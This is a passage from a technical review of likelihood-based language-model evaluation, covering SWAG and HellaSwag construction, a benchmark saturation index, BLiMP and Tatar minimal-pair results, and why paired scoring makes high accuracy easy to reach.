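Protein models can also assign a sequence a high likelihood for reasons unrelated to its function. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) noticed that many of the proteins with the highest scores contained repeated sections. They joined copies of 1,000 protein sections end to end and scored them with ESM2, a masked protein model. The model became almost certain of every amino acid. The same happened with random sequences with no biological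 function.

The model was using one copy to fill in the other. When Kantroo and colleagues hid the same position in both copies, the model became uncertain again. In one protein, they replaced an amino acid in the second copy with one that would fit poorly there. The model then predicted that poorly fitting amino acid in the first copy too.

Masked text models have the same problem with "Hong Kong". Reading from left to right reduces the effect, but the first copy of a repeated section can still help predict the second. The effect also depends on the model's design. CARP uses a different kind of network, and its predictions became almost certain only when the repeated section was shorter than about 70 amino acids.

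A mutation in one copy of a repeated section could therefore lower the likelihood by breaking the match, even if it didn't harm the protein. Kantroo and colleagues also cite evidence that protein models give systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from some species, because the training data contain more sequences from those species. Comparing a protein only with its own mutants, rather than with proteins from other species, avoids part of this problem.

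### Everyday events

Tests of everyday plausibility usually replace the whole ending of a story. The simplest way is to borrow an ending from another story. Higuchi and colleagues' largest speech model gave the right ending a higher likelihood than a random one 90.5% of the time, but a model may be able to do this just by matching the topic. Its accuracy fell to 63.2% when the wrong ending was superficially plausible.

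Plausible wrong endings are hard to produce in large numbers. People who write them tend to leave patterns in length or word choice, which a model can learn without using the events of the story. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) therefore used a language model to write the wrong endings for their benchmark, *SWAG*. It has 113,000 questions based on video captions, each with four possible endings.

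One item begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The correct ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The wrong ones include "is in the crowd, watching the dancers".

An LSTM wrote 1,023 endings for each caption. Zellers and colleagues then selected the most convincing ones with a method they called adversarial filtering:

1. Give each caption a small set of machine-written endings, and divide the captions at random into a training group and a test group.
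2. Train a classifier on the first group to distinguish the real endings from the machine-written ones.
3. In the second group, replace machine-written endings that the classifier easily recognises with others that it finds more convincing.
4. Divide the captions again and repeat until the classifier does little better than chance.

The classifier used only features of style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the words were. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed those that were gibberish or better than the real one.

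People scored 88% on SWAG, while the best models at its launch scored below 60%. Later in 2018, BERT passed 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG by training and testing it on versions of the dataset with information removed. Its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8% when it received the endings without the captions. When the words in those endings were also shuffled, it still scored 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. BERT had learned to recognise differences between human and machine writing, and could answer most questions without knowing what had happened in the video.

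The main weakness was the LSTM that wrote the endings. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because all the LSTM's endings were too easy to recognise. With endings from GPT, a newer OpenAI model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It has 70,000 questions, some based on video captions and others on articles from the how-to website WikiHow. The WikiHow endings are two sentences long, which gave GPT enough room to make mistakes that people would notice. Longer endings were easier for BERT to recognise as machine-written.

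| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the wrong endings | LSTM | GPT |
| Filter | Classifier using features of style | BERT |
| Source of the real endings | Video captions | Video captions and WikiHow |
| Best model at launch | Below 60% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

The best model on HellaSwag was the larger version of BERT, even though the filtering had targeted it. A copy trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, so most of what it had learned from the older benchmark did not transfer. Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better methods, reaching human accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card.

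The models in these first tests had trained on the benchmark's own questions. Testers now usually skip that training and use cloze scoring. Unlike minimal pairs, the endings differ in almost every word and often in length, so the result can depend on the scoring rule.

A model can assign a higher likelihood to the real ending simply because it is better English. One wrong ending in an item about sharpening knives includes the phrase "place a tube on the inner and corner", and a later audit found language errors in many other items. The model's training data may also have included the WikiHow article.

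Machine writing can have the opposite effect, because a language model tends to produce words that other language models also rate as probable. For SWAG, Zellers and colleagues avoided generating endings by searching for highly probable sentences, since those endings would have been too easy to distinguish from human writing. A sensible but unusual human ending could still receive a lower likelihood than a more predictable machine-written one.

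Zellers and colleagues expected that models would eventually solve HellaSwag too. They proposed replacing it with another dataset in the same format, using the best models of the time to write and filter the endings.

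## How high do current models score, and when does a score count as saturated?

Researchers often call a benchmark saturated without saying whether they mean that models have reached human accuracy or that scores have stopped rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition and applied it to 60 text benchmarks, including HellaSwag.

A benchmark is saturated, under one definition, if the best models' scores are too close together to rank the models reliably and are also near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the benchmark is stagnated. Neither term depends on human accuracy, because good human scores are often unavailable and a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

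If a benchmark is a valid test of some skill, saturation probably means the models have mastered that skill. Stagnation is harder to interpret, because the models may share a weakness, the items may be faulty, or the test may be too small to detect real differences.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top scores bunch together with an index between 0 and 1. It uses the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, and the number of test items, n:

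SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ n^α)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models' scores, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the test had used other items of the same kind. R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart, and 0.02 when they are two apart. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 "high" and one of at least 0.9 "very high".

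α controls how much the size of the test matters. In the usual formula for a standard error, α is 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the standard errors of the largest would be so small that those benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.

The table applies the formula to two benchmarks that the study did not cover. The first is the English part of *BLiMPPI*, the benchmark of polarity items. The second is the set of common-word pairs from *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), which rebuilt BLiMP's pairs with common or rare words. The accuracies are published scores, and the other figures are calculated from them.

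| | English BLiMPPI | FreqBLiMP, common words |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 212 | 67,000 |
| First model | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Fifth model | 98.6% | 77.3% |
| Effective number of pairs (α = 0.5) | 14.6 | 258.8 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.95 points | 3.64 points |
| R | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Index | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Index with α = 1 | 0.79 | Practically 0 |

On English BLiMPPI, the first model got 210 pairs right and the fifth got 209. A difference of one pair is too small to rank them, so a high index makes sense whichever α is used. On FreqBLiMP, the gap is about 870 of 67,000 pairs. With α = 1, that is 5.7 standard errors, which is too large to be chance. The default α counts the 67,000 pairs as only 259, so the same gap looks like noise.

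Neither setting is right for this kind of benchmark. FreqBLiMP's pairs come from 67 templates, so they are less informative than 67,000 independent items, which is a reason to discount them. But all the models answer the same pairs, which the formula doesn't account for. Some pairs are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty cancels out when you subtract one model's score from another's. A better method would compare the models pair by pair and check whether the gap between them is consistent across templates.

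The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the highest possible one, because the real limit is seldom known. A high index can therefore mean either saturation or stagnation. FreqBLiMP has an index of 0.88 and a best score of 78.6%, so if the models were indistinguishable, this would be stagnation.

For the same gap between models, the formula even gives a higher index when scores are middling, because the standard error is largest near 50% accuracy and shrinks towards 100%. If FreqBLiMP's first and fifth models had scored 99.5% and 98.2%, the gap would still be 1.3 points, but the index would fall from 0.88 to about 0.14.

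### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose developers regularly update its questions, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated. The leaderboards they used featured models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, so the results could differ for the models of late 2026.

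The count of 29 also depends on α. When α changed from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of the study's five, although most moved to a neighbouring band and the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting the saturated ones.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of the index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had a high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to an unchanging test, but they can't tell from their data whether that is the cause.

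Larger tests had lower indices. Part of this result comes from the formula, since adding items reduces the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. With the default α, a test with 100 times as many items has a standard error about a third as large. The practical advice still holds, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark made no clear difference:

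- **Answer format.** The 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options had about the same indices as the 31 that require free-form answers.
- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks with hidden questions did no better than public ones, but the sample had only four of them, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.
- **Templates.** The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46.
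- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks had lower indices, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. But the groups differed in age overall, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of benchmarks released at the same time would be.

### English BLiMP since 2020

BLiMP was not among the 60. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) has the broadest record of how BLiMP scores have changed. It reviews 337 articles on what transformer models learn about syntax, 25 of which reported BLiMP scores. In 7 of the 11 areas of grammar it compared, the best model matched or beat the people in the original study. The human scores are for individuals, who did worse than a majority vote.

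The best model with complete results was RoBERTa-large, a masked model from 2019. The average score across all the models was only 72%, but many were small. More than half of the models scored above 85% in each area of grammatical agreement, but more than half scored below 75% in binding, argument structure, polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. Models that did well in one area usually did well in others, with quantifiers the main exception.

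Models trained on more text scored higher, but the estimated gain was only about 2 points per additional trillion tokens. Models that read from left to right scored about 9 points lower than masked models trained on the same amount of text. Graichen and colleagues suggest that masked models represent sentences better because they learn from the words on both sides of a masked word. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring, since the two kinds of model need different methods. The review found no BLiMP results for masked models with over a billion parameters, so it can't show whether their advantage would last at larger sizes.

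White and Arase tested seven newer base models on BLiMP's original pairs. The table also gives their results on the common-word pairs, scored both by total log-probability and by the yes-or-no method.

| Model | Original BLiMP, total (%) | Common words, total (%) | Common words, yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81.9 | 78.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.1 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
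| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 | 78.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.5 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.9 | 78.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.4 | 78.6 | 81.9 |

GPT-2 scored 81.5% on BLiMP in the original study. Only one of these seven models did better, and by less than half a point. In 2025, Ide and colleagues tested six models, and the best, Mixtral, scored 82.5% by total log-probability. Left-to-right models have barely improved on this measure in about seven years, although they have improved greatly at most other tasks.

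Size made little difference either. The larger Llama beat the smaller one by half a point, while the larger Qwen and Gemma models scored slightly lower than the smaller ones. Mistral 7B, the oldest of the seven, scored highest.

The saturation index for the original pairs, calculated from these scores, is only moderate at 0.57, and with α = 1 it is practically 0. So although the level of the scores has stagnated, the benchmark can still separate the models statistically. The resulting order, however, has little to do with how capable the models are.

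All of these are open models, since most commercial ones don't expose the probabilities that the test needs.

### Why BLiMP scores stall near 80%

A model that scores 80% loses 20 points, for three reasons. Some pairs have disputed labels, so even a flawless judge of English would lose points on them. In other pairs, the two texts convey unequal messages, and a perfect predictor of text would sometimes choose the wrong one. The remaining errors reflect real gaps in what the model has learned, and only these should shrink as models improve.

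Disputed labels can explain about 4 points, since a majority vote of English speakers agreed with 96.4% of the labels Warstadt and colleagues checked. The raters had to choose one of the two sentences, so this figure doesn't show how unsure they were. Of the 348 pairs that Tang and Qu reanalysed, 50 had labels that fewer than three quarters of the raters agreed with.

White and Arase had three native speakers judge 180 of BLiMP's original pairs, from 12 paradigms, and let them answer "cannot decide". In the eight paradigms where models did worse with rarer words, the raters gave that answer 14.7% of the time. When they decided, they chose the intended sentence 99% of the time. So the labels in these paradigms are mostly right, but many of the contrasts are unclear even to native speakers.

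The same raters judged 540 of the newly generated pairs. Models scored 85.4% on these by the yes-or-no method, and 88.2% after White and Arase removed the pairs that fewer than two of the three raters supported. The removed pairs therefore accounted for only about 3 of the 15 points between the models' original score and 100%.

Some of the errors left near the top of a benchmark can be real model mistakes rather than bad labels. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected or removed faulty items in fifteen popular benchmarks. They found that leading models of the time still made mistakes on simple tasks, such as primary-school maths word problems, and that the faulty labels had hidden these failures.

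Different models also tend to fail the same BLiMP pairs. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on pairs whose labels most people supported. The models' accuracy was 15.7 points lower on pairs where the chatbot Gemini 3.8 Flash did not rate the intended sentence higher. The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only 23 such pairs, but random mistakes would not line up this way. The models must share either a gap in their grammar or a preference unrelated to grammar.

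### Telling unequal messages from real gaps

Hu and colleagues showed that an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than its grammatical counterpart if its message is much more common. More training data and parameters can't fix the failure on such a pair, and may even make it more consistent.

One of BLiMP's paradigms pairs a question containing "ever" with a statement, as in "Should Anna ever leave?" and "Anna should ever leave." The question is grammatical, but it also means something different, and a text is less likely to open with "Should Anna" than with "Anna should". The yes-or-no method mostly avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of two answers instead of two openings.

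The next table compares the two scoring methods on six paradigms, using White and Arase's common-word pairs. Scores for the total are averages over all seven base models. Scores for the yes-or-no method are averages over six, because it did not work for the smaller Gemma.

| Contrast | Total (%) | Yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever" in a question or a statement | 65.4 | 96.3 |
| "Herself" with the right or wrong noun nearby | 66.4 | 90.5 |
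| "Three strict studios ... two" or "three studios ... two strict" | 62.8 | 91.3 |
| "What" or "that" before a clause with a missing object | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| Adjectives such as "tedious" or "supposed" before "to treasure" | 46.8 | 46.2 |
| A question word moved out of a relative clause | 52.1 | 46.5 |

In the first three rows, the models did well when asked about the sentences but poorly when scored by sentence probability. They could evidently tell most of these sentences apart, so the low scores understate what they had learned.

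The pairs in the fourth row resemble "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find", where "what" is correct because "find" has no object. The models chose the question word in 24.7% of these pairs. In a companion paradigm, the verb has an object, so "that" is correct, and the models scored 96.0% by total log-probability, choosing the question word in only 4.0% of pairs. The missing object therefore made them more likely to choose the question word, but usually not enough to overcome what seems to be a preference for "that", the more common wording. Reporting either paradigm by itself would be misleading, since the 96.0% reflects this preference as much as the 24.7% does.

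The "tedious" row probably combines several problems. In White and Arase's example, "All girls are tedious to treasure" is paired with an ungrammatical sentence containing the very familiar phrase "supposed to". People have trouble with similar pairs too. For example, BLiMP's raters split evenly on a pair with "pleasant" and "apt" before "to flee from".

The relative-clause row is better evidence of a real gap. Models scored near chance with both methods, while individual people scored about 85% across BLiMP's island contrasts as a whole. Ide and colleagues' results for pairs that differ only in word order also suggest a real gap.

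Comparing model sizes helps distinguish between the explanations across the whole benchmark. On the common-word pairs, the larger Llama was only 0.2 points more accurate than the smaller one when scored by total log-probability, but 4.3 points more accurate with the yes-or-no method. For Qwen2.5, moving to the larger model lowered accuracy by 0.8 points with total log-probability and raised it by 3.7 with the yes-or-no method. If missing knowledge were the main cause of the low log-probability scores, the larger models' extra knowledge should have raised those scores too.

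Some of the improvement may come from being better at answering questions, since the smaller Gemma scored only 56.4% on the yes-or-no test for reasons other than grammar. But White and Arase also used a template method that involves no questions and puts a statement in front of each sentence. When models were scored by total log-probability on BLiMP's original pairs, a misleading noun inside a relative clause lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by a median of 22.3 points. With the template method, the loss was only 4.0 points. The models could evidently match most of these verbs to the right noun, although the plain sentence probabilities did not show it. One likely reason is that people often make this mistake in writing, as with "key" and "cabinets", which reduces the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect sentences even for a perfect predictor of text.

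Post-training can widen the gap between the two scoring methods. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B scored 59.1% on the common-word pairs by total log-probability and 89.0% by the yes-or-no method. White and Arase suggest that the probability a chat model assigns to a bare sentence may partly reflect the format of conversations. A chat model's low score by total log-probability is therefore weak evidence about its grammar.

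The best published yes-or-no results on BLiMP are around 89%, about 7 points below the majority vote of people. That difference is a rough estimate of the gap that remains after correcting for both the labels and the scoring rule. The estimate could be too high because the yes-or-no method introduces its own errors, and stronger models might close the gap.

### A benchmark that small models nearly solve

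*TatBLiMP* shows the opposite. It tests eight models on 1,248 pairs covering 16 areas of Tatar grammar. Each pair differs by one morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, such as a plural ending.

| Model | Training in Tatar | Total (%) | Per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TATlit, 478 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| Goldfish, 125 million | Trained from scratch | 97.4 | 95.8 |
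| Tweety, 7 billion | Adapted from Mistral | 95.6 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Not officially supported | 92.4 | 83.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 109 billion | Not officially supported | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Officially supported | 81.1 | 70.8 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | Not officially supported | 80.3 | 67.7 |
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | Lightly tuned | 73.6 | 63.9 |

The two smallest models scored highest, ahead of one with almost a thousand times as many parameters as Goldfish. Qwen3 officially supports Tatar but scored lower than two models whose developers don't list the language.

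Goldfish passed 97.4% of the pairs by total log-probability, so nearly all the pairs can be passed under this scoring rule. Bad labels and unequal messages therefore can't explain most of the 8 to 20 points that the four large multilingual models are missing. Those models have probably learned less Tatar than Goldfish. We can't make the same argument for English BLiMP, because no left-to-right model in the studies above comes close to 97% on it.

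The design of the pairs may partly explain the difference. Changing one morpheme usually leaves the intended message clear, and a native speaker checked every pair. Several of BLiMP's paradigms swap whole words or rearrange the sentence, which makes the messages harder to match. English models also score much higher on some other benchmarks than on BLiMP. For example, Llama 3 scored 99.0% on agreement in MultiBLiMP.

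Whether TatBLiMP is saturated depends on which models are compared. For the top five, the saturation index is only 0.12, because their scores range from 88.9% to 97.5%. But the scores of TATlit and Goldfish differ by about one pair, and the index for those two alone would be above 0.99. The benchmark can no longer separate the best models trained on Tatar, though it can still rank multilingual models.

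The choice of scoring rule affects the weaker models most. Dividing each sentence's log-probability by its number of bytes lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 81.1% to 70.8%, but TATlit's by less than 2 points. Dividing can reverse a result when the wrong sentence is longer. Tatar uses a singular noun after a number, so "биш китап" ("five book") is correct and "биш китаплар" ("five books") is not. The plural ending adds three Cyrillic letters, or six bytes. Suppose the correct sentence has a log-probability of −40 and 80 bytes, and the wrong one has −42 and 86 bytes. The correct sentence has the higher total, but the wrong one scores higher per byte (−0.488 against −0.500).

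In this example, a model needs a margin of more than 3 to pass under both rules. The results suggest that the models trained on Tatar usually have large enough margins and the multilingual models often don't. *TatBLiMP* uses the per-byte score as its main measure, but that score favours the ungrammatical sentence in pairs like this one. Qwen3's 70.8% is therefore not necessarily a better estimate of its grammar than its 81.1%.

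About a quarter of the grammatical sentences come from published Tatar literature, so a model trained on literary texts may have seen some of them. Such exposure is unlikely to fully explain the high scores, because about three quarters of the pairs don't use these sentences and the two leading models failed only about 3% of all pairs. The highest meaningful score is also unknown, because the developers have not yet collected independent judgments from a group of Tatar speakers.

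The models trained on Tatar score close to 100% in most of the 16 areas. Their remaining errors are mainly in binding, islands, relative clauses and nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun-like form. But the list of areas is based on a Turkish benchmark that was itself based on English BLiMP, and it leaves out vowel harmony, one of the most noticeable features of Tatar, which requires the vowels in an ending to match those in the word. A Tatar speaker would immediately notice "китапләр" instead of "китаплар" for "books". The benchmark excludes such errors because it only allows altered forms that are real words, so a score of 97% doesn't measure whether a model has learned vowel harmony.

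## Why does the format become easy for a strong model?

Small models can score close to 100% on the Tatar pairs. Several features of likelihood comparison make such high scores easier to reach, even when every pair is sound. Accuracy counts a pair as correct however slightly the model prefers the right text. Pairing removes most of the variation that makes probability a poor guide to grammar, and training directly improves the probabilities that the test compares. When most pairs are easy, only a few can distinguish good models from one another.

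### Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin

A tiny positive margin counts as much as a large one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which BERT passes by scoring the acceptable sentence at −0.8 and the unacceptable one at −6.0. It would also have passed if the acceptable sentence had scored −5.9.

The same improvement in a model's margins raises accuracy less when accuracy is already high. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. Raising the average margin from 0 to 2 lifts accuracy from 50% to 69%, but raising it from 6 to 8 lifts accuracy only from 93% to 98%, because the model already got most of the pairs right.

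Margins and accuracy can move in opposite directions. White and Arase report that on their versions of BLiMP, Mistral 7B's average margin rose from 2.73 with common words to 2.81 with the rarest, while its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.7%.

Reporting the average margin instead of accuracy would not solve the problem. With White and Arase's template method, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B had a larger average margin on the common-word pairs than the base model (3.60 against 2.98) but passed fewer of them (66.1% against 80.3%). A minority of pairs with very large margins can raise the average even when the model fails many others. Publishing the whole distribution of margins would be more informative.

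With more than two options, accuracy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the probability passes if three wrong answers have 20% each, but fails if one of them has the whole 60%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that the log-probability of the right answer closely follows training compute, while accuracy follows it much less closely because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

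### Pairing cancels what the two texts share

Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes most of the effect of their topic on their probabilities. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people can tell a faint signal from noise, provides a way to calculate how much this helps.

Take the log-probabilities of many good texts and of their altered counterparts. Three numbers describe them:

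- σ is the standard deviation within each group, which measures how widely the log-probabilities vary.
- d is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations.
- r is the correlation within pairs. It is 0 if a good text's log-probability gives no information about its counterpart's, and 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly.

The average margin is dσ. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is rσ²:

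variance of the margin = σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 − r)

The standard deviation of the margin is the square root of this, σ√(2(1 − r)). If the margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of them above zero depends only on how many standard deviations the average lies above zero:

accuracy = Φ(dσ ÷ (σ√(2(1 − r)))) = Φ(d ÷ √(2(1 − r)))

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

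The table uses d = 0.9 and σ = 10, so the average margin is 9 in every row.

| Correlation within pairs (r) | Standard deviation of the margin | Average margin ÷ standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 0.64 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.01 | 98% |

A model with the same average preference for good texts scores 74% or 98% depending on how closely the texts in each pair are matched. The first row is equivalent to comparing a random good text with a random bad one. A model's probabilities can therefore separate unpaired sentences poorly, as Hu and colleagues found, and still rank most pairs correctly. For instance, with d = 0.36 and r = 0.9, the model would be right 60% of the time on unpaired texts and 79% on pairs.

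In the simplest version of Hu and colleagues' account of messages and errors, an error lowers the log-probability of every sentence by the same amount. The correlation is then 1, all the margins are equal, and accuracy is 100% however small d is. Better-matched pairs therefore make a test easier. They remove variation that has nothing to do with grammar, so the higher score is a fairer measure of whether the model responds to the error, but it also leaves less room for a stronger model to do better.

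White and Arase's experiment shows how much of a change in log-probability can cancel when paired sentences are compared. Between the sets with the most common and the rarest words, log-probability fell by an average of 2.58 per word, or about 20 for a typical eight-word sentence. The average margin between paired sentences fell only from 2.70 to 2.62, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The word combinations also became much less familiar. In the rarest-word set, 86.3% of the related word pairs they checked, such as a verb and its object, did not occur in a large collection of American English, compared with 9.3% in BLiMP's original sentences.

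The formula assumes that both groups of log-probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread, that the margins are also normal, and that one d and one r describe all the pairs. The last assumption clearly fails for BLiMP. The formula gives an accuracy above 50% whenever d is positive, but White and Arase's seven base models averaged less than 50% on seven of the 67 common-word paradigms. The formula therefore suits a single paradigm better than a whole benchmark.

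### Training improves the quantity that the test measures

Developers train a language model to reduce its loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to each token of the training text. The benchmark score comes from comparing the log-probabilities the model gives to the paired texts, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Many other tests, such as writing a working program, require it to produce a long answer without a serious mistake.

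The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a model can make "annoy" more likely after "The cats" only by making other tokens less likely, usually including "annoys". Each plural subject followed by a plural verb in the training text shifts probability in this direction, and ordinary English contains a huge number of them. Reducing the loss therefore tends to widen the gap between the correct and incorrect verb forms in common patterns, even without training on the test.

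Rare patterns affect the average loss much less than common ones. If a model raises the probability it gives the correct form from 0.4 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 0.81. The average loss then falls by 0.016 if the pattern affects one token in 50, but by less than a millionth if it affects one token in a million. A model can therefore improve greatly at predicting text without learning the rare pattern.

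Even on common patterns, training doesn't widen the margin indefinitely. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each text, including texts with errors. A wider margin than those frequencies imply would make the predictions slightly worse.

### What happens during training

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. Grammar scores on BLiMP improved most between 1 million and 100 million words, and nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million. Scores for filler-gap sentences and islands rose later and more gradually. These constructions are rarer, which could explain the delay if models learn common patterns first, but their complexity may also contribute.

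*BLiMPPI* reports a similar result for polarity items, which are rarer. It tested seven small models at successive checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Each model trained on about 20 million words of a single language, repeated ten times. Accuracy had levelled off by the fifth checkpoint for every language except Turkish. The Turkish model rose above chance only at the fourth checkpoint, probably because of how its tokeniser splits the negative ending on verbs.

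Across languages, models also did worse on these words than on subject-verb agreement, which is far more common. Six models averaged 89.7% on *BLiMPPI* and 94.4% on MultiBLiMP in the 28 languages that both benchmarks cover. The strongest model, Gemma 3 27B, did equally well on both. OLMo 2 32B, which was also weak on agreement, scored 11.3 points lower on *BLiMPPI*. This fits the idea that a model needs more exposure to a language to learn its rarer patterns, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways too.

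The improvement can be sudden. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) tested checkpoints of the smaller Pythia models over their first 10 billion tokens of training. BLiMP scores began to rise suddenly after about 512 million tokens. By then, some of the models' attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use, had started to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject.

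Aoyama and Wilcox then trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty that discouraged these links. These models scored lower on BLiMP, and the stronger penalty lowered scores more. This suggests that the gain does not come only from learning which words are common, although such a penalty could also harm a model in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained BERT from 25 different random starting points and found no significant correlation between the strength of the links and a model's final score.

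Models keep improving at predicting text long after this early rise. Earlier research that Aoyama and Wilcox review found that part of this later improvement, especially in larger models, comes from predicting rare words better. In a minimal pair, a rare noun usually appears in both sentences. A model that predicts the noun better will give both sentences a higher probability, so most of the improvement cancels out when the two are compared.

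### Easy pairs leave few that can separate good models

A model that has learned nothing relevant still passes about half the pairs. If it has learned the contrast in a share k of the pairs and effectively guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 50% + k ÷ 2

Learning the contrast in another 10% of the pairs therefore adds only 5 points. With four options, it would add 7.5.

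Easy pairs shrink the differences between models' scores much further. In a hypothetical test of 100 pairs, every current model passes the same 90, so the models below differ only in how many of the ten hard contrasts they have learned.

| Model | Hard contrasts learned | Hard pairs passed, on average | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 5 | 95% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 7 | 97% |
| C | 8 of 10 | 9 | 99% |

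Model C has learned most of the hard material and model A none of it, but both scores look excellent. Chance could also easily hide the difference. C might pass four pairs that A fails and agree with A on the rest, but if two equally good models disagreed on four pairs, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. A hundred pairs like the ten hard ones would give average scores of 50%, 70% and 90%.

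Real benchmarks show the same imbalance. *BLiMPPI* divides its pairs by whether a 5-gram model can solve them, and it can solve about two thirds. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 98.9% on these easier pairs and from 79.4% to 96.1% on the rest, so the smaller, harder group separated the models much better.

How easy a pair is also depends on the language. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model passed 208 of the 212 English pairs, and the 27-billion-parameter model passed 210. On the 47 Icelandic pairs, they passed 32 and 44. The format and type of contrast are the same in both languages, but the smaller model had presumably learned much less Icelandic.

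In White and Arase's common-word set, the seven base models averaged more than 90% on 21 of the 67 paradigms, which leaves little room to distinguish better models from worse ones. They averaged almost 100% on one that tests whether a sentence needs a pronoun such as "he" or a reflexive such as "himself". On other paradigms, the models scored far below 50%, the score expected from guessing, because they consistently preferred the wrong sentence. The lowest average, 13.5%, was on a longer version of the contrast between "what" and "that".

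### Why larger models do not always score higher

The explanation so far suggests that larger models should score at least as well as smaller ones, because they usually predict text better. More specifically, Hu and colleagues expect a better model to assign less probability to errors and more similar probabilities to different plausible messages. Both changes should make good and bad sentences easier to separate.

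On some benchmarks, accuracy rises with model size. Beauchemin and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy on their Quebec French pairs. The Gemma 3 models also improved with size on *BLiMPPI*, averaging 87.9% with 1 billion parameters and 97.9% with 27 billion.

Larger models score about the same as smaller ones on English BLiMP. Accuracy records only which sentence in a pair gets the higher likelihood, not by how much, but this can't explain why scores stopped rising. If accuracy were hiding stronger preferences, the larger models should have wider margins. On BLiMP's original pairs, the average margin rose only from 3.34 to 3.40 between the two Llamas, and it fell from 3.76 to 3.63 for Qwen and from 3.51 to 3.24 for Gemma.

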